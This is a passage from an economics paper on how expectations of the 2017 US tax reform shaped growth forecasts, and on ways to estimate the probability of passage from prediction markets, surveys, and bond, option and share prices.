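| November 2017 | House bill | 20% from 2018 | Full cost at once until the end of 2022 |
| November 2017 | Senate bill | 20% from 2019 | Full cost at once until the end of 2022 |
| 22 December 2017 | TCJA | 21% from 2018 | Full cost at once until the end of 2022, then a falling share |

The direction of the change in the corporate rate was public from the start. But forecasters could not reasonably guess that a reform was coming until November 2016, when Republicans won the presidency and kept both houses of Congress.

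It is harder to say when forecasters could have predicted the size of the tax cut. Every plan that gave a corporate rate put it at 15% or 20%, so more than a year ahead, a forecaster could have guessed the final rate to within a few points. But the package's total cost depended on what else Congress changed to pay for the lower rate. In autumn 2016, the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, estimated that the House blueprint would cost $3.1 trillion over ten years and the campaign plan $6.2 trillion. The president's May 2017 budget assumed that the reform would cost nothing. The range narrowed only in October, when Congress adopted a budget resolution that allowed for tax cuts of up to $1.5 trillion.

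The composition of the reform also changed. The blueprint would have paid for much of the rate cut with a border adjustment, which would have taxed imports and exempted exports. Brown and Pugliese (2017), in *No Clear Path Forward on Health Care Reform*, reported on 28 July that the six leaders drafting the reform had dropped the adjustment that week, and did not expect specifics until later in the autumn. That summer, McGuireWoods Consulting's *Tax Policy Update* also cited White House comments that details would not come until September. The SPF panel submitted its August forecasts during this wait, when the most recent joint document contained no corporate rate.

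The effective date of the corporate rate cut remained undecided longest. The Senate bill delayed it until 2019 (Tax Notes, *CBO Reviews Finance Committee's Reconciliation Recommendations*). Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation (2017) estimated that this bill would reduce revenue by $38 billion in fiscal year 2018 and $225 billion in 2019. The final law moved the rate cut up to January 2018, and the committee's estimate of the 2018 revenue loss rose to about $136 billion, although the ten-year cost hardly changed.

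That shift was large enough to alter growth forecasts. On 14 December, forecasters whose commentary appeared on Action Forex, a financial news site, estimated that the tax cuts would add 0.1 percentage points to growth in 2018 and 0.3 in 2019. Within days, the final agreement moved more of the cuts into 2018, and they suggested that the 2018 figure might now be 0.2, mostly because of the change in timing.

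### The argument that there was no official draft

Furno uses forecasts from summer 2017. He argues that they are unlikely to contain much anticipation because there was no official draft until the autumn, so forecasters had no clear indication of the reform's size or contents. He also cites evidence from betting odds, but accepts that he cannot rule out anticipation completely.

Some forecasters did behave as he supposes. The team on Action Forex first included tax cuts in December 2017, so by its own account its September forecast was free of expectations about them. The IMF also removed the stimulus it had assumed from its forecast in June, after talks with American officials failed to clarify what Congress would pass.

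The best evidence comes from the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee in December 2016, because its members reported both what they had assumed and why. The charts released with Potter's *Material for the Briefing on Financial Developments and Open Market Operations* (2016) show that eight of the 17 officials who submitted projections had included no change in fiscal policy. Many of the eight explained that the uncertainty was very large or that they did not yet have enough information to make a reasonable assumption about the size of any change. Their reasons are almost the same as Furno's argument.

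The other nine had the same information but included a change anyway. Most of them assumed a stimulus about as large as the Federal Reserve's staff had assumed. Since September, they had raised their forecasts for 2018 growth by an average of 0.12 percentage points, while the eight who included no change had lowered theirs by 0.01. Both groups had seen the same economic data in between, so the difference of 0.13 points is an estimate of how much the expected stimulus added to the nine forecasts. The estimate is rough because the groups are small and the officials chose their own group. Averaged over all 17 forecasts, the effect is about 0.07 points. The nine also expected the Federal Reserve to respond. They raised their forecasts for its interest rate at the end of 2018 by a quarter of a point, which helps explain why they added so little to growth.

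A more basic problem with the argument is that a forecaster who doesn't know the size of a reform can still expect it to have some effect. Suppose she gives a tax cut a 30% chance of passing and thinks that, if it passes, it is equally likely to add 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7 points to growth. The average of these is 0.4, so she adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 points to her forecast. If she then learned from a draft that the effect would be exactly 0.4, she would add the same 0.12. Not knowing the size makes her less certain of the forecast but doesn't remove the contamination.

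It would do so only if she were also unsure of the direction, so that the possible gains and losses cancelled out. The IMF was in roughly this position in June 2017, when its staff saw risks on both sides. But most forecasters expected a net tax cut, and for them the direction had been clear since the election.

Earlier plans, though not official drafts, had also named rates, but forecasters do not seem to have copied them. Wells Fargo's economists assumed a five-point cut, which would have left the rate at 30%, while the blueprint had proposed 20% and the president 15%. They presumably expected Congress to pass a smaller cut. Their caution kept b small, and in this respect the lack of an official draft did limit contamination, though probably not by much. Bank of the West (2017) estimated that the final bill would add about 0.3 points to growth in both 2018 and 2019, only 0.1 points more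 than its earlier estimate. Wells Fargo's estimate for 2018, which was based on a guess, had been 0.2 points.

IHS Markit, the consultancy whose forecast Florida adopted, also seems to have factored in tax cuts without waiting for a draft. A chart in Minnesota Management and Budget's *Revenue and Economic Update* (2017) shows that it raised its forecast for 2018 growth from 2.2% in November 2016 to 2.6% in January 2017. Expected tax cuts are the most likely reason, although share prices and business confidence had also risen.

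Much of this evidence comes from the winter after the election, when expectations of a tax cut were high, but Furno uses forecasts from the following summer. By then the IMF had removed the stimulus from its forecast, while Wells Fargo and IHS Markit still included one. The lack of a draft therefore suggests that the summer forecasts were less contaminated, but it is weak evidence that they were free of contamination. This argument is stronger for business investment and corporate tax revenue, which depended on details nobody had yet published, than for output as a whole.

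### The tax cut in the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts

The Federal Reserve staff's forecasts are a good test of the argument because the minutes of each meeting describe how the forecast changed, so readers can follow one assumption from the election to the law. In December 2016, the staff assumed a personal income tax cut worth 1% of GDP, starting in the third quarter of 2017. They estimated its direct effect at 0.7% of GDP by the end of 2019, excluding knock-on effects and financial market reactions, and expected households to adjust their spending over three years.

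In March 2017, Federal Reserve staff assumed a later start for the fiscal expansion in their forecast. This would have lowered their forecast of GDP, but according to the minutes, higher share prices and a lower dollar than they had previously assumed cancelled out the effect. The minutes for May and June, which The Fiscal Times reprinted, describe the expansion as a "maintained assumption" that supported growth through 2019. In July, the staff still assumed an expansion, but a smaller and shorter one. Lower paths for the dollar and long-term interest rates offset most of the effect on GDP, according to the Federal Reserve.

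The joint framework of 27 September gave the Federal Reserve staff a corporate tax rate and a plan for investment deductions. Yet at the next meeting, which ended on 1 November, they left their growth forecast beyond 2017 "essentially unrevised", according to minutes reported by The Fiscal Times. The House published its bill the following day. In December, the staff assumed a larger income tax cut, beginning in 2018, and raised their growth forecast modestly.

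The staff had therefore included a tax cut in their forecasts for more than ten months before either house of Congress had a bill, and they enlarged it in response to the bill. This is strong evidence against the view that forecasters leave a reform out until they see a draft, but it fits a weaker version of Furno's argument, that they include too little of it. If the staff's July assumption was well below the cuts Congress passed, the gap between outcomes and their July forecast misses only part of the reform's effect.

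The staff's headline growth forecasts do not show any of this. The staff forecast 2.0% growth for 2018 in September 2016, before they assumed any tax cut, and 2.0% in December, after they had added one. In July 2017, just after they had reduced the assumed tax cut, the forecast was 2.2%, according to the charts released with Potter's *Material for the Briefing on Financial Developments and Open Market Operations* (2017). An evaluator who saw only these numbers might conclude that the staff had ignored the reform until after July.

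The offsets may not be a coincidence. Investors who expect a tax cut push up interest rates and the dollar, which slows the economy. When they begin to doubt it will happen, both fall back. If the staff became more doubtful at about the same time as investors, they would have removed some stimulus from the forecast just as lower interest rates and a weaker dollar removed some of the drag. The contamination in their GDP forecast could then be small throughout, even if the forecasts for consumption, exports and investment contained larger errors in opposite directions.

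### When forecasters expect the wrong kind of tax cut

An evaluator should assess contamination separately for each outcome because, although the formula is the same, b differs for consumption, investment and tax revenue. The composition of the expected reform determines which values are large.

The tax cut that the Federal Reserve staff assumed in December 2016 mainly affects their forecast of consumption. A personal tax cut raises households' after-tax income, and they spend part of it. Consumer spending is about two-thirds of US GDP, so a direct effect of 0.7% of GDP would make consumption about 1% higher by the end of 2019. An evaluator who used this forecast as a baseline would underestimate both the effect on consumption and the fall in personal tax revenue, because the forecast already includes a cut. The baseline for investment could be too high or too low, because stronger consumer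 demand encourages firms to invest, but the higher interest rates that the staff assumed discourage it. The forecast of corporate tax revenue is nearly free of expectations about the reform, because nothing in the assumed package changed the corporate rate.

Other forecasters assumed packages of similar size with different contents. In January, the San Francisco Fed's *FedViews* (2017) assumed personal and corporate tax cuts totaling about 1% of GDP, and gave 0.6% of GDP as a plausible estimate of the extra spending that households and businesses would want. That is close to the staff's 0.7%, so the two assumptions contaminate the forecasts of total demand about equally. But only the San Francisco forecast would show lower corporate taxes.

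Florida's February 2017 forecast included personal and corporate income tax cuts but left out the border adjustment and the new incentives for capital spending then under discussion in Washington, according to the Florida Office of Economic and Demographic Research. This makes it a much better baseline for studying the TCJA's equipment deductions than one might expect from its optimistic consumption figures. It is still not entirely free of expectations about the reform, because firms that expect their customers to spend more also plan to buy more equipment.

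In Furno's model, a lower tax rate and a faster deduction have very different effects on investment, so it matters which one a forecaster expected. American firms could already deduct the cost of most equipment quickly before the reform, so the corporate tax discouraged little new investment. By his calculation, the effective tax rate on an additional investment was about 3.2% before the TCJA and 0.3% after it. A lower statutory rate therefore left firms with more profit but changed few investment decisions. If firms can deduct costs only as assets wear out, his model predicts an investment response three times as large. A forecaster who used a model of that kind in 2017 could have greatly overestimated the effect of a corporate rate cut on investment, even if she guessed the new rate correctly.

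The Federal Reserve staff's first guess was about the right size. In December 2016 they assumed a tax cut of 1% of GDP, and in January 2018 William Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, said the law would reduce federal revenue by about that much in both 2018 and 2019. The corporate rate received most of the attention, but Bank of the West estimated that the law would reduce personal tax revenue by $787 billion over the first five years and business tax revenue by $508 billion, which makes about three-fifths of the cut personal. The staff's guess was a fair approximation for household income and a very poor one for corporate profits, and it became less accurate in size when they scaled it back in July.

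### How a delay moves contamination to another year

In 2017, forecasters kept having to postpone the tax cut they expected. Capital Economics' *Tax reform delay means we need to tweak our GDP forecast* shows what this does to a baseline. The consultancy had assumed that Congress would pass a fiscal stimulus in time to raise growth in 2017. As the prospect of an early deal faded, it moved the date to the start of 2018 and changed its forecasts as follows:

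| | Before the revision (%) | After the revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2017 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Growth in 2018 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Total growth over both years | 5.1 | 4.9 |

The economy grew by about 2.9% in 2018, so the outcome gap for that year is 0.6 points from the earlier forecast and 0.4 from the later one. The later gap is smaller because Capital Economics had moved the expected stimulus into 2018. This timing was nearly right, since the president signed the law only days before the year began. Predicting the timing of the reform more accurately made the later forecast a worse baseline for 2018 growth.

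The earlier forecast for 2018 also reflects expectations about the reform, but it may be biased in the opposite direction. A temporary stimulus raises growth when it arrives and lowers it when it fades, which is why Capital Economics expected growth to drop to 1.8% in 2019. If it had originally expected the stimulus to start fading in 2018, its earlier forecast for that year would be below the no-reform baseline, and the gap of 0.6 would overstate the reform's effect.

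The starting point also affects the result. Comparing GDP in 2018 with GDP in 2016 requires the forecast of total growth over both years. The revision lowered that total from 5.1% to 4.9%, so by this measure the later forecast includes less stimulus. Furno sets each variable to 100 in 2017 and compares its path from there with the forecast, which in effect measures growth after 2017. With that design, a delay that moves expected stimulus from 2017 into 2018 adds to the contamination.

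The delay at Capital Economics was not unusual. In March 2017, when the Federal Reserve's staff postponed their own assumed expansion, several Fed officials expected no meaningful stimulus until 2018. Forecasters who still assumed a tax cut that summer were therefore increasingly likely to place it in 2018, the year that evaluators of the TCJA most want to study. Such a delay can raise the forecast for one year even if the forecaster is no more confident that the reform will pass, so a rise in one year's forecast should always be read together with the forecasts for the years on either side.

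### The Tax Reform Act of 1986

The TCJA became law 12 weeks after the joint framework appeared. The previous large reform of US corporate tax took nearly two years to go from its first detailed draft to the president's signature, so Furno's argument would be of almost no use in evaluating that reform.

The US Treasury published a full tax reform plan in November 1984. It proposed cutting the corporate rate from 46% to 33% and ending the investment tax credit, which let firms subtract up to 10% of the cost of new equipment from their tax bill. President Reagan's proposal in May 1985 kept both changes. The House passed a bill with a rate of 36% in December 1985, the Senate passed one with 33% in June 1986, and the law signed on 22 October 1986 set the rate at 34%. Every version ended the credit, and the law did so retroactively from the start of 1986.

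By the end of 1985, forecasters knew the direction of the reform, the corporate rate to within a few points, that the reform would end the credit, and the end date the House wanted. They were much less sure that the reform would pass. In April 1986, the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee suspended work on the bill after members had added many exemptions, and many in Washington thought it was dead. Less than three weeks later, the committee unanimously approved a new version. Detailed drafts gave forecasters a good estimate of b while p rose and fell, whereas in the summer of 2017 they had to guess at both.

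To find a forecast that predates any detailed draft, an evaluator would have to go back to the autumn of 1984, more than two years before the first full year under the new law. Forecasts that far ahead have large errors, so her estimate would be free of anticipation effects but very imprecise.

An evaluator may not need such an early forecast for every outcome. The drafters of the 1986 reform aimed to keep total revenue unchanged, and the law raised corporate taxes by roughly $120 billion over five years while cutting individual taxes by about the same amount. A forecaster who expected it to pass had no strong reason to change her GDP forecast, but she had good reason to lower her forecast for equipment investment, because the investment tax credit was ending. An evaluator could therefore reasonably accept a forecast from the summer of 1986 as a baseline for GDP but reject the same forecaster's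 figure for equipment investment.

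## Measuring how likely forecasters thought the reform was

Drafts and announcements show what forecasters could have known about a reform, but not how likely they thought it was to pass. Few forecasters publish that probability, p. To find it, an evaluator can look at prediction markets, where people bet on political events, polls of forecasters, or the prices of assets that would gain or lose value if the reform passed. In the summer of 2017, market and poll figures for an American tax reform ranged from 10% to 76%. Much of the disagreement disappears once the evaluator checks which event each figure refers to, by what date, and whether the figure is a probability at all.

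### Prediction markets

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually a dollar, if an event happens by a stated date and nothing otherwise. A price of 30 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a chance of about 30%, because anyone who thought the event more likely would expect to profit by buying.

Furno cites betting odds from PredictIt, an American market that caters to academic researchers. After the November 2016 election, traders thought a corporate tax cut almost certain. The odds fell as months passed without legislation, reached about 30% in the summer of 2017, and rose again in the autumn once Republicans had introduced a bill. Furno uses summer forecasts mainly because the odds were lowest then.

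Furno gives neither the wording of the contract nor its deadline. Fortune's *Here’s What Betting Markets Tell Us About Trump’s Next Move* (2017) reports PredictIt's odds on 20 April for several events "by the end of 2017". Traders gave an individual tax cut a 40% chance and thought a corporate one slightly more likely than not. Furno's contract probably had the same deadline. If so, its price could have fallen that summer because traders came to doubt that Congress would ever cut the tax, or only because time was running out. A contract that expired in December 2017 would have been worth nothing even if every trader had been certain of a tax cut in February 2018.

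The wording of a question can matter as much as its deadline. Good Judgment Open's *Before 16 February 2018, will President Trump sign legislation* (2017) was a question on a public forecasting site about a cut in the top corporate tax rate. It opened on 17 November, and under its rules the date the cut took effect was "immaterial". If the president had signed the Senate's version, which delayed the rate cut until 2019, yes would still have been the correct answer. An evaluator of 2018 outcomes who took p from this question would therefore have included cases in which the main provision was not yet in effect.

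Prediction markets also have weaknesses. PredictIt limited each trader to $850 and each question to 5,000 traders, so a few well-informed people could not bet enough to correct a wrong price. Langer and Lemoine (2020), in *What Were the Odds*, note that many events have no contract, that some contracts cover only part of an event, and that trading can be thin. They also warn that traders may not share the beliefs of investors in general. Furno similarly worries that traders may not share the beliefs of professional forecasters, whose beliefs matter for a forecast.

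On the other hand, David Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research, told Fortune that prediction markets seem well calibrated on whether a particular bill will pass, meaning that about 30% of the bills they price at 30 cents do pass. That is some reason to trust the 30% as the chance of a corporate tax cut by December, but it isn't evidence of what economists were assuming in their growth forecasts.

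### Polls of forecasters

Polls at least question economists and forecasters directly. Bloomberg asked economists about tax cuts between 4 and 9 August 2017, while the Survey of Professional Forecasters was collecting the forecasts that Furno uses. According to InvestmentNews' *In poll, economists say they expect Congress to pass tax cuts* (2017), 29 of 38 (76%) expected Congress to pass them by November 2018, the month of the midterm elections. Among NABE's forecasters, the share expecting corporate tax reform by the end of 2018 fell from 79% in June to 73%, and the share expecting individual tax cuts fell from 83% to 73%.

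Neither headcount is a probability. If the economists Bloomberg polled answered yes whenever they thought the chance of a tax cut was above one half, their average probability could have been anywhere from about 38% to about 88%. It would be about 38% if the 29 who said yes were barely convinced and the other nine thought a tax cut impossible, and about 88% if the 29 were certain and the other nine put the chance at just under one half.

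The share of economists who said yes can also change by much more or much less than their confidence does. If every economist who said yes had gone from 90% to 60% confident over the summer, the share would have stayed at 76%. If they had gone from 51% to 49%, it would have dropped to zero.

A better poll asks each economist for a probability and averages the answers. The Wall Street Journal did this in August 2017 for a different event, a government shutdown, and the average forecaster saw a 22% chance of one, according to Fox Business' *Risks of Fiscal Mishap Rise as Debt and Budget Deadlines Loom*. If the newspaper had asked for a yes or no, most forecasters would presumably have said no, and a reader might have concluded that they had dismissed the risk.

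NABE asked for probabilities of tax reform that summer, in a separate survey of 184 members between 18 July and 2 August. MNI's *Half of Economists See 2 Or Fewer Fed Hikes in '18* reports median answers of 10% for 2017 and 15% for 2018. The question was about "meaningful, revenue-neutral tax reform", so the TCJA, which was not revenue-neutral, would not have counted. The low medians therefore don't show that forecasts from that summer were almost free of expectations about the TCJA. In the same survey, 72% of respondents expected tax and spending policy to raise the deficit above the official ten-year projection, so many of them may have thought an unfunded tax cut much more likely than the reform NABE described.

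Even if the survey question is well worded, the average probability can lead to the wrong correction when forecasters who think a reform more likely also expect it to have a larger effect. Suppose half a panel gives a tax cut an 80% chance and thinks it would add 0.6 points to growth, while the other half gives it a 20% chance and thinks it would add 0.2 points. The first group has added 0.48 points to its forecasts and the second 0.04, an average of 0.26. Multiplying the average probability of 50% by the average effect of 0.4 points gives only 0.20. The evaluator would do better to ask each forecaster how much the reform had added to her forecast.

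Bloomberg came close to asking this. Among the economists who had allowed for an effect, the median was 0.2 points of growth in 2018. If that is the amount they had added to their forecasts, it is already p·b, and an evaluator should not multiply it by a probability again. The figure also excludes economists who had allowed for no effect, so the average across the whole panel must have been smaller than the average among those who had allowed for one. The panel's median forecast of 2.3% growth in 2018 came from a wider group of 71 economists, and it is unknown how many of them had allowed for a tax cut.

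### How a price of 30% and a poll share of 76% can both be right

The figures for 2017 look less contradictory with their events and deadlines beside them.

| Dates in 2017 | Who gave the figure | Event | Deadline | Figure | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | PredictIt traders | Individual tax cut | End of 2017 | 40% | Price |
| 18 July to 2 August | NABE members | Revenue-neutral tax reform | End of 2017 | 10% | Median probability |
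| Summer | PredictIt traders | Corporate tax cut | Probably end of 2017 | About 30% | Price |
| 4 to 9 August | Bloomberg's economists | Tax cuts | November 2018 | 76% | Share answering yes |
| 24 August to 7 September | NABE forecasters | Corporate tax reform | End of 2018 | 73% | Share answering yes |

In early August, PredictIt traders had about five months left, while Bloomberg's economists were looking 15 months ahead. Suppose everyone in both groups saw a 30% chance of a tax cut by December 2017 and another 30% chance of one between January and November 2018. The contract would trade at 30 cents. Each economist would put the total at 60%, which is more likely than not, so the share answering yes could be 76% or even 100%.

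In August 2017, the chairman of the House tax-writing committee said Congress was on track to finish tax reform that year, but admitted that the goal was "aggressive". Republicans had just failed to repeal Barack Obama's health-care law. An economist could easily have doubted the timetable and still expected the party to cut taxes before the next election.

For growth in 2018, the contract's deadline is closer to the right one but a little too strict, because Congress could have passed a tax cut in February 2018 and backdated it to January. If a law passed during 2018 had on average half as much effect on that year's growth as one passed by the December deadline, the evaluator should use 30% plus half of the other 30% in the example, or 45%. For the level of GDP in 2019, she should use close to the full 60%.

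By November, the poll had become the better guide. Haire (2017), in *US NABE Outlook*, reports that 82% of the forecasters NABE polled between 6 and 15 November expected corporate tax reform by the end of 2018, and 76% placed it in the first quarter of that year. If reform had passed in that quarter, a contract that expired on 31 December 2017 would have paid nothing, yet the tax cut would have affected nearly all of 2018. Anyone who took p from the contract would therefore have underestimated how much of the reform the panel's forecasts contained.

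The choice also depends on the outcome. PredictIt's April prices were lower for an individual tax cut than for a corporate one, so an evaluator who studies both consumption and corporate tax revenue may need a different p for each.

### Tax-exempt and taxable bonds

Traders in financial markets indirectly bet far more money on tax policy than PredictIt allowed. Interest on bonds issued by American states and cities is free of federal income tax. If a taxable bond yields 7% and an investor pays tax at 31%, she keeps 4.83%, so she will accept a tax-exempt yield of 4.83% on an equally safe bond. The ratio of the two yields therefore shows the tax rate that investors expect to pay.

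In *Tax News Shocks and Consumption*, Kueng builds a model on this relationship, using bonds of many maturities and explaining the difference between the yields by expected top income tax rates and a risk premium. He tests it on the presidential elections of 1980, 1992 and 2000 and finds that bond markets predicted later tax reforms remarkably well, both soon after the election and further ahead.

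The 1992 election shows how to calculate a probability from such prices. Bill Clinton campaigned on higher taxes for top earners, and in 1993 Congress raised the top rate from 31% to 39.6%. Suppose, using invented yields, that taxable bonds yield 7% at every maturity and a one-year tax-exempt bond yields 4.83%. Investors then expect to pay 31% over the coming year. If a two-year tax-exempt bond yields 4.68%, the implied tax rate averages about 33.15% over the two years, so the implied rate for the second year is 35.3%. That is halfway between the old rate and the new one, so investors see a 50% chance that the higher rate will apply in the second year.

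Bond maturities therefore serve the same purpose as contract deadlines. An evaluator who wants p for a particular year can compare bonds that mature just before and just after it, which no single prediction-market contract allows. But she has to know the rate that investors expected if the reform passed. If they had expected a top rate of 50%, the same yields would imply a probability of about 23%.

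The method would be of little use for the TCJA because it measures expectations of the top income tax rate, which the act lowered only from 39.6% to 37%. With taxable yields at 4%, that change would raise tax-exempt yields by about a tenth of a percentage point, and a 30% chance of it would raise them by 0.03 points. Ordinary changes in how investors judge the safety of city finances, or in how easily they can sell the bonds, could hide so small an effect. The method suits large changes in the top rate, like those of the early 1980s.

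### Option prices

Langer and Lemoine extract probabilities from the prices of share options. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a later date. If that fixed price is very high, the option may have value only if some event sends the share up. Suppose such an option was worth $0.24 the day before the event and $2.00 the day after, with no other news in between. Investors must have given the event a 12% chance, because $0.24 is 12% of $2.00.

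The ratio is too high if the option would have kept some value without the event. If it would still have been worth $0.10, its price beforehand would have been 0.12 × 2.00 + 0.88 × 0.10, or about $0.33, and the ratio would be 16% instead of 12%. Langer and Lemoine therefore treat the ratio as an upper limit, and tighten it by using only options with extreme prices on firms whose shares moved a lot.

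Their other method starts from how uncertain investors were just before the event. Suppose a share will be worth $105 if the event happens and $100 if it does not, and investors give the event a 12% chance. The share trades at $100.60 and jumps by $4.40 if the event happens. Before the event, the variance due to the unknown outcome is 0.12 × 0.88 × 5², or 2.64. Dividing by the square of the jump gives 2.64 / 19.36 = 0.136, which is p / (1 − p) when p is 12%. An evaluator cannot observe the $100 or the 12%, but she can observe the jump and estimate the variance from the fall in option prices once the outcome is known. The method requires that investors know the date of the event in advance and that the share be about equally volatile afterwards whether or not the event happens.

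Langer and Lemoine applied both methods to the Republican sweep in the November 2016 election and got nearly identical probabilities of about 12%. Polls, bookmakers and prediction markets had implied probabilities from 7% to 26%.

If a tax cut like the TCJA required a Republican sweep, its probability just before the election was at most 12%, and lower if Republicans might have won and then failed to pass one. The IMF later attributed 0.4 points of growth to its assumed package. Weighted by a 12% probability, an effect of that size would have added less than 0.05 points to a forecast made just before the election.

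The methods are much less helpful for the summer of 2017. They measure p just before an event that settles whether a reform will happen, and nothing settled the tax question in July or August. An evaluator could apply them to the Senate's vote in December, but this would give her the probability in December rather than in the summer.

Option prices yield what economists call risk-neutral probabilities, which give more weight to bad outcomes than investors' actual beliefs do. This is because investors will pay extra for a dollar that arrives in bad times. Suppose they believe a tax cut has a 30% chance of passing and value a dollar 10% more if the tax cut fails. The probability in option prices is then 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 1.1), or 28%. Langer and Lemoine want the risk-neutral probability because it is the right one for correcting a study of share prices, but an evaluator who is correcting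 a growth forecast needs the 30%. The difference is trivial here, but it would be larger for a reform that investors associated with a financial crisis.

### Shares of high-tax and low-tax firms

Firms that pay the most tax gain the most from a corporate tax cut. If their stocks rise relative to those of firms that pay little, investors have probably become more confident that the cut will happen. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of news that affects all firms alike. In *Unequal Rewards to Firms*, Wagner, Zeckhauser and Ziegler (2018) followed roughly 1,460 American companies through the seven weeks in which Congress passed the TCJA. For each stage of the bill's passage, they estimated how a firm's stock return varied with its effective tax rate, measured as cash taxes paid divided by profit.

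| Stage in 2017 | Extra return for a firm with a tax rate ten points higher (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| House bill introduced, 2 November | 0.16 |
| House vote, 16 November | −0.06 |
| First trading day after the Senate vote, 4 December | 0.20 |
| Whole period, 2 November to 22 December | 0.39 |

Investors seem to have learned little from the House vote, which most of them presumably expected. The Senate vote mattered far more, and about half of the total gain came on that one trading day. Republicans had a majority of only two in the Senate, and Wagner and colleagues think the bill could really have failed until the senators voted.

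Turning these returns into a probability requires an estimate of the extra return that high-tax firms would earn if the reform went from impossible to certain. A rough calculation shows how much the probability depends on this estimate. The TCJA cut the statutory rate by two-fifths. If a firm's effective rate falls in the same proportion, from 30% to 18%, its after-tax profit rises by 17%. For a firm that goes from 20% to 12%, profit rises by 10%. A firm with an effective rate ten points higher should therefore see its share price rise by about 7 percentage points more. The extra return for high-tax firms from the start of November was only 0.39 points, about a twentieth of that, which would mean that investors already thought the reform was about 94% likely.

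That is close to the 95% that Borochin and colleagues estimate for a month before passage, but it is hard to reconcile with a Senate vote that might have failed. The cash tax a firm pays in a single year is a poor measure of what it would gain from a lower rate, so the true advantage of the high-tax firms in this sample could have been well below 7 points. If it was 1 point, the same returns imply a probability of 61%. Other provisions also moved prices. The proposed tax on cash that companies had accumulated abroad rose from 12% in the first House bill to 15.5% in the law, and shares in international firms underperformed.

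Share prices also reflect the chance of a tax cut at any date, because they depend on profits for many years ahead. A shareholder who waits another year for a permanent cut loses only one year's saving. Investors could therefore have been nearly certain of a cut eventually while PredictIt traders gave it a 30% chance by December. This means a probability inferred from share prices is likely to be too high for correcting a forecast of 2018 growth.

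Forecasters also don't necessarily agree with investors. In NABE's March 2017 survey, a majority of the panel expected both corporate tax reform and individual tax cuts in the second half of that year, but 70% thought that markets were overpricing the impact of expected policies. Those panelists may have thought the policies less likely than investors did, or expected them to have smaller effects.

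Comparing firms' share prices is a more reliable guide to the direction of change in p than to its level. An evaluator with two forecasts made a month apart can check whether high-tax firms' shares rose or fell relative to low-tax firms' in between, and so whether p probably rose or fell. She should allow a few days for prices to settle. Wagner, Zeckhauser and Ziegler found in *Company Stock Price Reactions to the 2016 Election Shock* (2017) that investors priced simple consequences of the election, such as lower tax rates, faster than complicated ones, such as the effect on firms with foreign business.

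### Combining betting odds with share prices

When a prediction market and a share price respond to the same bill, an evaluator can use the prediction market to estimate how likely investors thought the bill was to pass. Langer and Lemoine list Meng (2017) among the researchers who take event probabilities from prediction markets. Meng studied the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions. The House passed it in 2009 but the Senate never voted on it, so there was no day on which investors learned that it had become law. However, investors and bettors both revised their expectations many times.

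Suppose the probability that such a bill passes falls from 50% to 40% in a week, and shares in the firms it would hurt rise by 0.3% relative to similar firms. If a change of 10 percentage points moves their value by 0.3%, going from no chance of passage to certainty would cost them about 3%. Averaging over many such weeks reduces the influence of other news. The calculation needs only changes in the probability, so it works equally well for a bill that fails.

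The evaluator can then use that 3% to translate share price movements into changes in p for weeks when nobody was trading a contract. For a tax reform, she would do the same with the gap between high-tax and low-tax firms, so she would not have to guess what ten points of tax are worth.

She would have to choose carefully which weeks to use for the TCJA. During the summer of 2017, the price of a contract expiring in December could fall just because Congress was running late. Investors who still expected a tax cut in 2018 had little reason to sell high-tax shares, so the contract's price would drop while the shares barely moved. If she used those weeks, she would conclude that the reform was worth little to those firms, and every later movement in their shares would look like a large change in its probability.

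## Looking for traces of the reform in the forecasts

Bettors and investors may not share forecasters' beliefs, so an evaluator should also look at the forecasts. If forecasters expected a reform, their forecasts should have changed when its prospects did, and those who included it should have published different numbers from those who left it out. Both patterns are hard to detect, because economic news also changes forecasts and can hide the reform's influence or be mistaken for it.

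### One forecast at successive dates

The simplest check is to compare forecasts of one outcome, such as growth in 2018, made at successive dates. Kopp and colleagues did this because their baseline, the IMF's forecast from autumn 2017, might already have included some of the TCJA's benefits. They looked at forecasts going back to 2015, well before anyone was discussing the law, and found "no systematic change" in the forecasts of 2018 growth.

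Their chart has one panel for GDP growth in 2018 and one for growth in business investment. Each plots forecasts made from spring 2015 to autumn 2017 by IMF staff and by Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys private forecasters. Kopp and colleagues report no statistical test, so they base their finding on how the lines look.

The IMF's revisions show how much such a chart can miss. In October 2016, just before the election, the IMF forecast 2.1% growth for 2018. It raised the forecast to 2.5% while it assumed a tax cut, lowered it to 2.1% in July 2017 and raised it to 2.3% that October. This series has no trend, so "no systematic change" is a fair description, yet the January and April 2017 forecasts contained about 0.4 points of expected reform. A bump of that size is easy to overlook on an axis that runs from 0 to 3%. The IMF also publishes its full forecasts only in spring and autumn,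 so a chart of those forecasts would show 2.1, 2.5 and 2.3 and leave out the fall to 2.1 in July.

This does little to weaken the baseline that Kopp and colleagues chose, because the IMF stated that its autumn 2017 forecast assumed unchanged policies. But evaluators most need the check for forecasters who state no assumption, such as the private panels, and the IMF example suggests that the check could easily miss contamination in their forecasts.

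The reason is clear from the formula. Let B₁ and B₂ be a forecaster's estimates of the no-reform baseline at two dates. Her revision between them is

F₂ − F₁ = (B₂ − B₁) + (p₂b₂ − p₁b₁)

The first bracket is economic news, and the second is the change in the reform effect she expects. A flat path means only that the two brackets sum to zero. This can happen if she never considered the reform, if she included it from the start and never changed her mind, or if bad economic news offset her growing confidence that it would pass.

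The path therefore has to begin before anyone expected the reform, which for the TCJA means before November 2016. Going back to 2015 adds less than it seems to, because forecasts made three years ahead are usually close to the economy's long-run growth rate. The early part of the path would probably be flat anyway.

### The jump in forecasts after the law passed

Hassett (2018), who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, used forecast revisions for a different purpose in a speech in April 2018. He wanted to show that forecasters expected the TCJA to raise growth. His main evidence was the Blue Chip consensus, the average of about 50 private forecasts. It was roughly flat for most of 2017, and as late as November it put growth in 2018 at 2.3% to 2.4%. By April 2018, it had risen to 2.8%. Other forecasters had also raised their numbers for 2018:

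| Forecaster | Before the law (%) | After the law (%) | Revision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 2.0 (June 2017) | 3.3 (April 2018) | 1.3 |
| Blue Chip average | 2.3 to 2.4 (November 2017) | 2.8 (April 2018) | about 0.5 |
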